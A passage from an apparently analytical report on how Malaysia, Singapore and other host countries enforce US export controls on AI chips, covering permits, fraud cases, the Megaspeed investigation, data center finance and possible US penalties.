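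Less than a month later, the ministry changed part of that position. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), a notice dated 14 July, immediately required a permit for all exports, transhipments and transits of such chips. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days beforehand. The notice says that businesses should respect international obligations "to avoid any secondary sanctions", a fairly open acknowledgement that the ministry was considering how the United States might respond.

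MITI based the permit requirement on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all provision for goods that are not on Malaysia's list of strategic items. Section 12 requires notification only if the exporter knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will misuse the item or use it for a restricted activity. The requirement is therefore narrower than the first sentence of the notice suggests. For example, a Malaysian operator sending a faulty server back to Taiwan for repair would not seem to need a permit.

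The notice also doesn't define "US origin". US law covers Nvidia's chips wherever they are made, but a Malaysian exporter could argue that a server made in Taiwan is of Taiwanese origin. MITI would presumably reject the argument, but clearer wording would have prevented it.

The Malaysian permit requirement also doesn't cover renting, which is a more important omission. A company in Hangzhou that rents chips in Johor needs no permit because it doesn't move the chips across a border. The engineers with the hard drives would not have needed one either, because they took home a model and left the chips in place.

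| Transaction | Malaysian permit? | US licence, since November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Importing GB300s into Johor | No | Yes, unless the buyer is US-headquartered and the exporter reports the shipment |
| Selling them to another Malaysian company | No | Yes, with the same exclusion |
| Sending them from Johor to Shenzhen | Yes | Yes |
| Renting 10,000 B200s in Johor to a developer in Hangzhou | No | Yes, for new chips or a change of use; for existing services by 17 February 2027 |

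Malaysia notified the World Trade Organization of the permit on 17 July 2026, a year after introducing it. WTO members must report limits on the quantity of goods they import or export, and state which exception to the trade rules they rely on. The WTO's entry (2026) classes the permit as "non-automatic licensing", meaning the ministry can refuse to grant it. Malaysia cited the exceptions for national security and for protecting life and health, along with a 2004 United Nations resolution on weapons of mass destruction. This presents the permit as Malaysia's own security measure, which may be easier to defend in Beijing than helping with an American embargo.

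The entry still classes AI chips as "unlisted" goods. When MITI announced the permit, it described the measure as a way to close gaps while it considered adding the chips to the strategic list. A year later, it had evidently not added them. Listing the chips would probably settle the question about section 12, because exporters would no longer have to judge their customer's intentions to know whether they need a permit.

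### Malaysia in November 2026

The permit requirement gave Malaysia a law to enforce, but the government was slow to suspect violations. On 10 November 2026, days after the Megaspeed scandal broke, Johari said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence and no formal request from a foreign government. Two days later he said "I cannot see what law" would apply if the company had bought GPUs for its own use in data centers.

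His ministry soon became more cautious. On 13 November it announced the customs checks and said that visits to Speedmatrix's data centers did not mean it had cleared the company. By 18 November Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The ministry's shift began before BIS published its remote access rule on 16 November, but Malaysian officials were already expecting new US controls.

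On the same day, Johari told data center operators to comply with the US rules, which he said would give investors "clear direction". But Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he was also asking US officials to explain the licensing requirements and how the rule treats services to third parties. He planned to pass the details on to all 117 projects once Washington had officially supplied them. He also said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had illegally re-exported chips, and that he wanted to see the shipping manifests before accusing anyone.

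On 24 November MITI asked data center operators to shut out the seven companies on the Entity List. Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms* quotes the ministry as "advising" operators, and MITI named no penalty for operators that ignore the advice. The advice covers more than the US listing, which restricts the supply of goods, software and technology to a company but doesn't in itself forbid anyone to rent the company data center space.

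Advice is probably enough for most landlords. A bank executive told Teoh that "no lender will touch you" once the United States opens an investigation, and a developer with billions of ringgit in loans can't ignore that risk. A small operator that owns its building and plans no further purchases has less to fear.

### Singapore's fraud investigations

In principle, Singapore's government doesn't enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but it prosecutes people who use fraud to get around them. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has said he wants "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", according to *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (by the journalist Wong, 2026).

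Prosecutors in Singapore can bring a fraud case without proving that anyone broke a US rule. If a buyer tells a supplier that servers will stay in Malaysia while planning to send them to China, the lie can be an offence in Singapore. Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies with offences that included this kind of fraud, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years.

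Proving a false declaration can still be difficult, as the Megaspeed investigation shows. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), police and customs officers began investigating the company in February 2025 over possible false declarations about servers. They learned of the American interest only on 24 June, when BIS agents arrived for a check that the ministry describes as voluntary. The Commerce Department had opened its own investigation in 2024, so the two governments had been looking into the same company separately for about four months.

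The servers had passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market. To show that a declaration was false, police needed to know where the servers went next, and those records were in other countries. They also wanted information from the American server maker Supermicro, which gave them little. Singapore raised this with US authorities in July 2025 and has asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help several times since that September. It says it has received only limited assistance.

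In February 2026 the police concluded that they lacked evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information about her role, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. She left the same day. The police are still investigating six other people, but none has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

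This is Singapore's account, and Singapore has reason to emphasise what others failed to provide because it faces questions about why it let a suspect leave. Washington may have had good reasons not to share evidence, since US prosecutors were pursuing Supermicro employees themselves and investigators often avoid sharing evidence before a trial. The digital development minister, Josephine Teo, declined to speculate about US motives, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). Even so, the case doesn't fit the usual complaint that host governments delay while Washington pushes for action. Suppliers hold the sales records, Singapore has the declarations and Malaysia has the data centers, and the three governments had not combined this evidence.

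Singapore's approach, like Malaysia's permit, leaves a gap for renting. An operator that openly rents chips to a Chinese company has not lied to anyone, so a fraud charge would not apply. The US rule may narrow this gap because suppliers now have to ask who will use the chips. A buyer in Singapore who gives a false answer to get them could face a fraud charge there.

Singapore has also tried to limit the new licence requirement's effect on legitimate users. Teo said the government was talking to affected businesses and US officials about how these users could keep their access to AI infrastructure, and noted that about 6,000 American companies operate in Singapore.

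### Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil and Japan

Five of the seven blacklisted companies are in Malaysia or Singapore, so the affair put those two governments under the most pressure to act.

Indonesia's sovereign wealth fund appears to own part of the building in Batam that houses Oracle's chips. Oracle only has to report to BIS to bring in more chips, so the new licence requirement should do the fund's investment little harm. The Indonesian data center that rented 2,300 Blackwells to the Shanghai company INF Tech is far above the threshold for Chinese customers. US officials will probably need the Indonesian government's help to find out whether that service continues after February, or to search PT Megaspeed's premises.

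Thailand has one company on the blacklist and faces the same licence requirement as Indonesia. Brazil had few AI chips on record in 2025, so the rule mainly affects projects not yet built. Those owned by American companies are exempt.

Japan isn't one of the five listed countries, so BIS doesn't see every purchase there in advance. If the Japanese provider that serves Tencent needs a licence and doesn't apply for one, Japanese officials may be better placed to notice than American ones. Japan has closer security ties to the United States than Malaysia does, but enforcing the US controls would mean acting against a Japanese company that had a $1.2 billion contract and broke no Japanese rule by renting out chips.

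### Early economic effects

Most of the bad news from Malaysia in November came out before BIS filed the rule on 16 November. YTL Power, whose group owns the data center that Speedmatrix used, lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion, in the week of 10 November. At the same time, bankers told Teoh that lenders had halted about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers and expected delays of up to six months. Investors were reacting to both the Megaspeed affair and the controls they expected to follow, and nobody can yet separate the effects of the two.

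| Evidence | Who supplied it | Before or after the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| RM123.5 billion of data center and cloud investment approved to September | Malaysia's investment authority | Before |
| YTL Power down by an eighth | Share prices | Before |
| About half of planned financing deals halted | Unnamed bankers | Before |
| $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled | The research firm SemiAnalysis | After |
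| Up to half of future capacity in South-east Asia "may not happen" | An unnamed former project manager | After, but a forecast |

SemiAnalysis's figure is the best evidence of what happened after the rule, though it covers more than Malaysia and combines delays with cancellations, which differ greatly in their financial effect. In the Carnegie model of data center finances, a six-month delay reduces an American site's life-cycle value by about 3.5 percent. A developer with American customers could survive that loss, but one who built for a single Chinese tenant and loses that tenant may have no project left.

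People who make a living from the industry have offered most of the forecasts. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that "capital has not fled the market" but had become more selective. Data center companies told one banker that demand still exceeds supply. That may be true, but the banker pointed out that they can't sell computing power if the GPUs don't arrive.

Focus Malaysia's *US AI chip curbs cloud data centre boom, but Malaysia holds firm* reports that in June the bank RHB considered Malaysian builders fairly safe because the largest contractors worked mainly for non-Chinese hyperscalers. RHB thought the risk lay with mechanical and electrical subcontractors that had Chinese clients. It was commenting on BIS's May 2026 guidance, which did not affect existing rentals, so its view is of little use in predicting how the November rule will affect landlords. Its reasoning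 about builders still seems sound, since American hyperscalers are exempt from the new destination licence. RHB saw cancellations by multinational hyperscalers as the main danger, and the rule gives them no obvious reason to cancel.

The market intelligence firm DC Byte finds that Malaysia has more than half of the data center capacity under construction in a group of South-east Asian countries that also includes Indonesia, Thailand, the Philippines and Vietnam. The controls will therefore probably affect Malaysia first. The effects would appear in electricity readings sooner than in investment approvals, because a data hall that loses its tenant uses less power within days, while a cancelled project can stay on the approved list for years.

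### Would hosts turn to Chinese chips?

Opponents of strict controls often warn that hosts will buy from Huawei if Washington makes Nvidia chips too hard to get. Hosts have some reason to encourage this belief, since it improves their bargaining position.

Chinese chips are too scarce for the threat to mean much today. David Feith puts Huawei's 2026 production at between 155,000 and 400,000 H100-equivalents. DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor alone had an estimated 584,000 in October. Matching that with Huawei chips would take about a year and a half of Huawei's output at the high estimate and almost four years at the low one. To supply Johor, Huawei would also have to leave some customers in China without chips.

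Chinese chips would also be a poor fit for Johor, because they do less work per watt and the state is short of electricity. Europe 2031's figures imply that they deliver less than half as much computing as the world average for the same power. A developer in Hangzhou would gain little from renting Huawei chips in Malaysia unless it was serving users in the region.

Beijing could still send a few thousand chips abroad for political reasons, perhaps for a government or university project. Those chips would be useful as a demonstration, but they would not replace the Nvidia chips on a commercial campus.

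The threat could become more serious later. A data center that opened in 2026 would probably order its next set of chips around 2030. If Chinese production grows quickly by then, a Malaysian operator might be able to choose Chinese chips, though it would still have to rewrite software and persuade its customers to move. The threat is therefore a better reason for Washington to treat its partners well over the next few years than to relax the rules now.

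### Washington's penalties for hosts

Under the November rule, countries that "tolerate evasion" risk import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower standing in the US export control system. The Bureau of Industry and Security adds that foreign companies and individuals who take part in evasion could face temporary export bans and Entity List designations.

The threat of new licence requirements puts little pressure on Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because all five are already subject to them. New requirements would matter more to Japan or to any other country that smugglers might use next. For the five, the practical danger is that BIS could approve applications more slowly, which it can do without announcing a penalty. Import restrictions would be much harsher, since they could harm Malaysian exporters that have nothing to do with AI.

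Penalties on a whole country would also hurt American companies there. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have invested in Malaysia, and trade disputes could disrupt their projects even if their own chips stayed exempt. Action against individual companies avoids this problem, and BIS has tried that first. It blacklisted the Megaspeed companies a week after it filed the rule.

It is also unclear how much a government must do to avoid being accused of tolerating evasion. Malaysia requires permits for exports, has advised landlords to drop seven tenants and is investigating one of them. But it doesn't forbid operators from renting to Chinese companies or require them to name their customers. BIS could reasonably call that cooperation or tolerance, depending on what it wanted from Malaysia at the time.

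All these penalties affect future trade. Focus Malaysia cites industry estimates that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have gone abroad during the year when some exporters doubted whether the headquarters test still applied. If some of those chips now go missing, or still serve Chinese customers above the threshold after February, Washington can block further sales to the owner, but only the host government can send someone to the data center.
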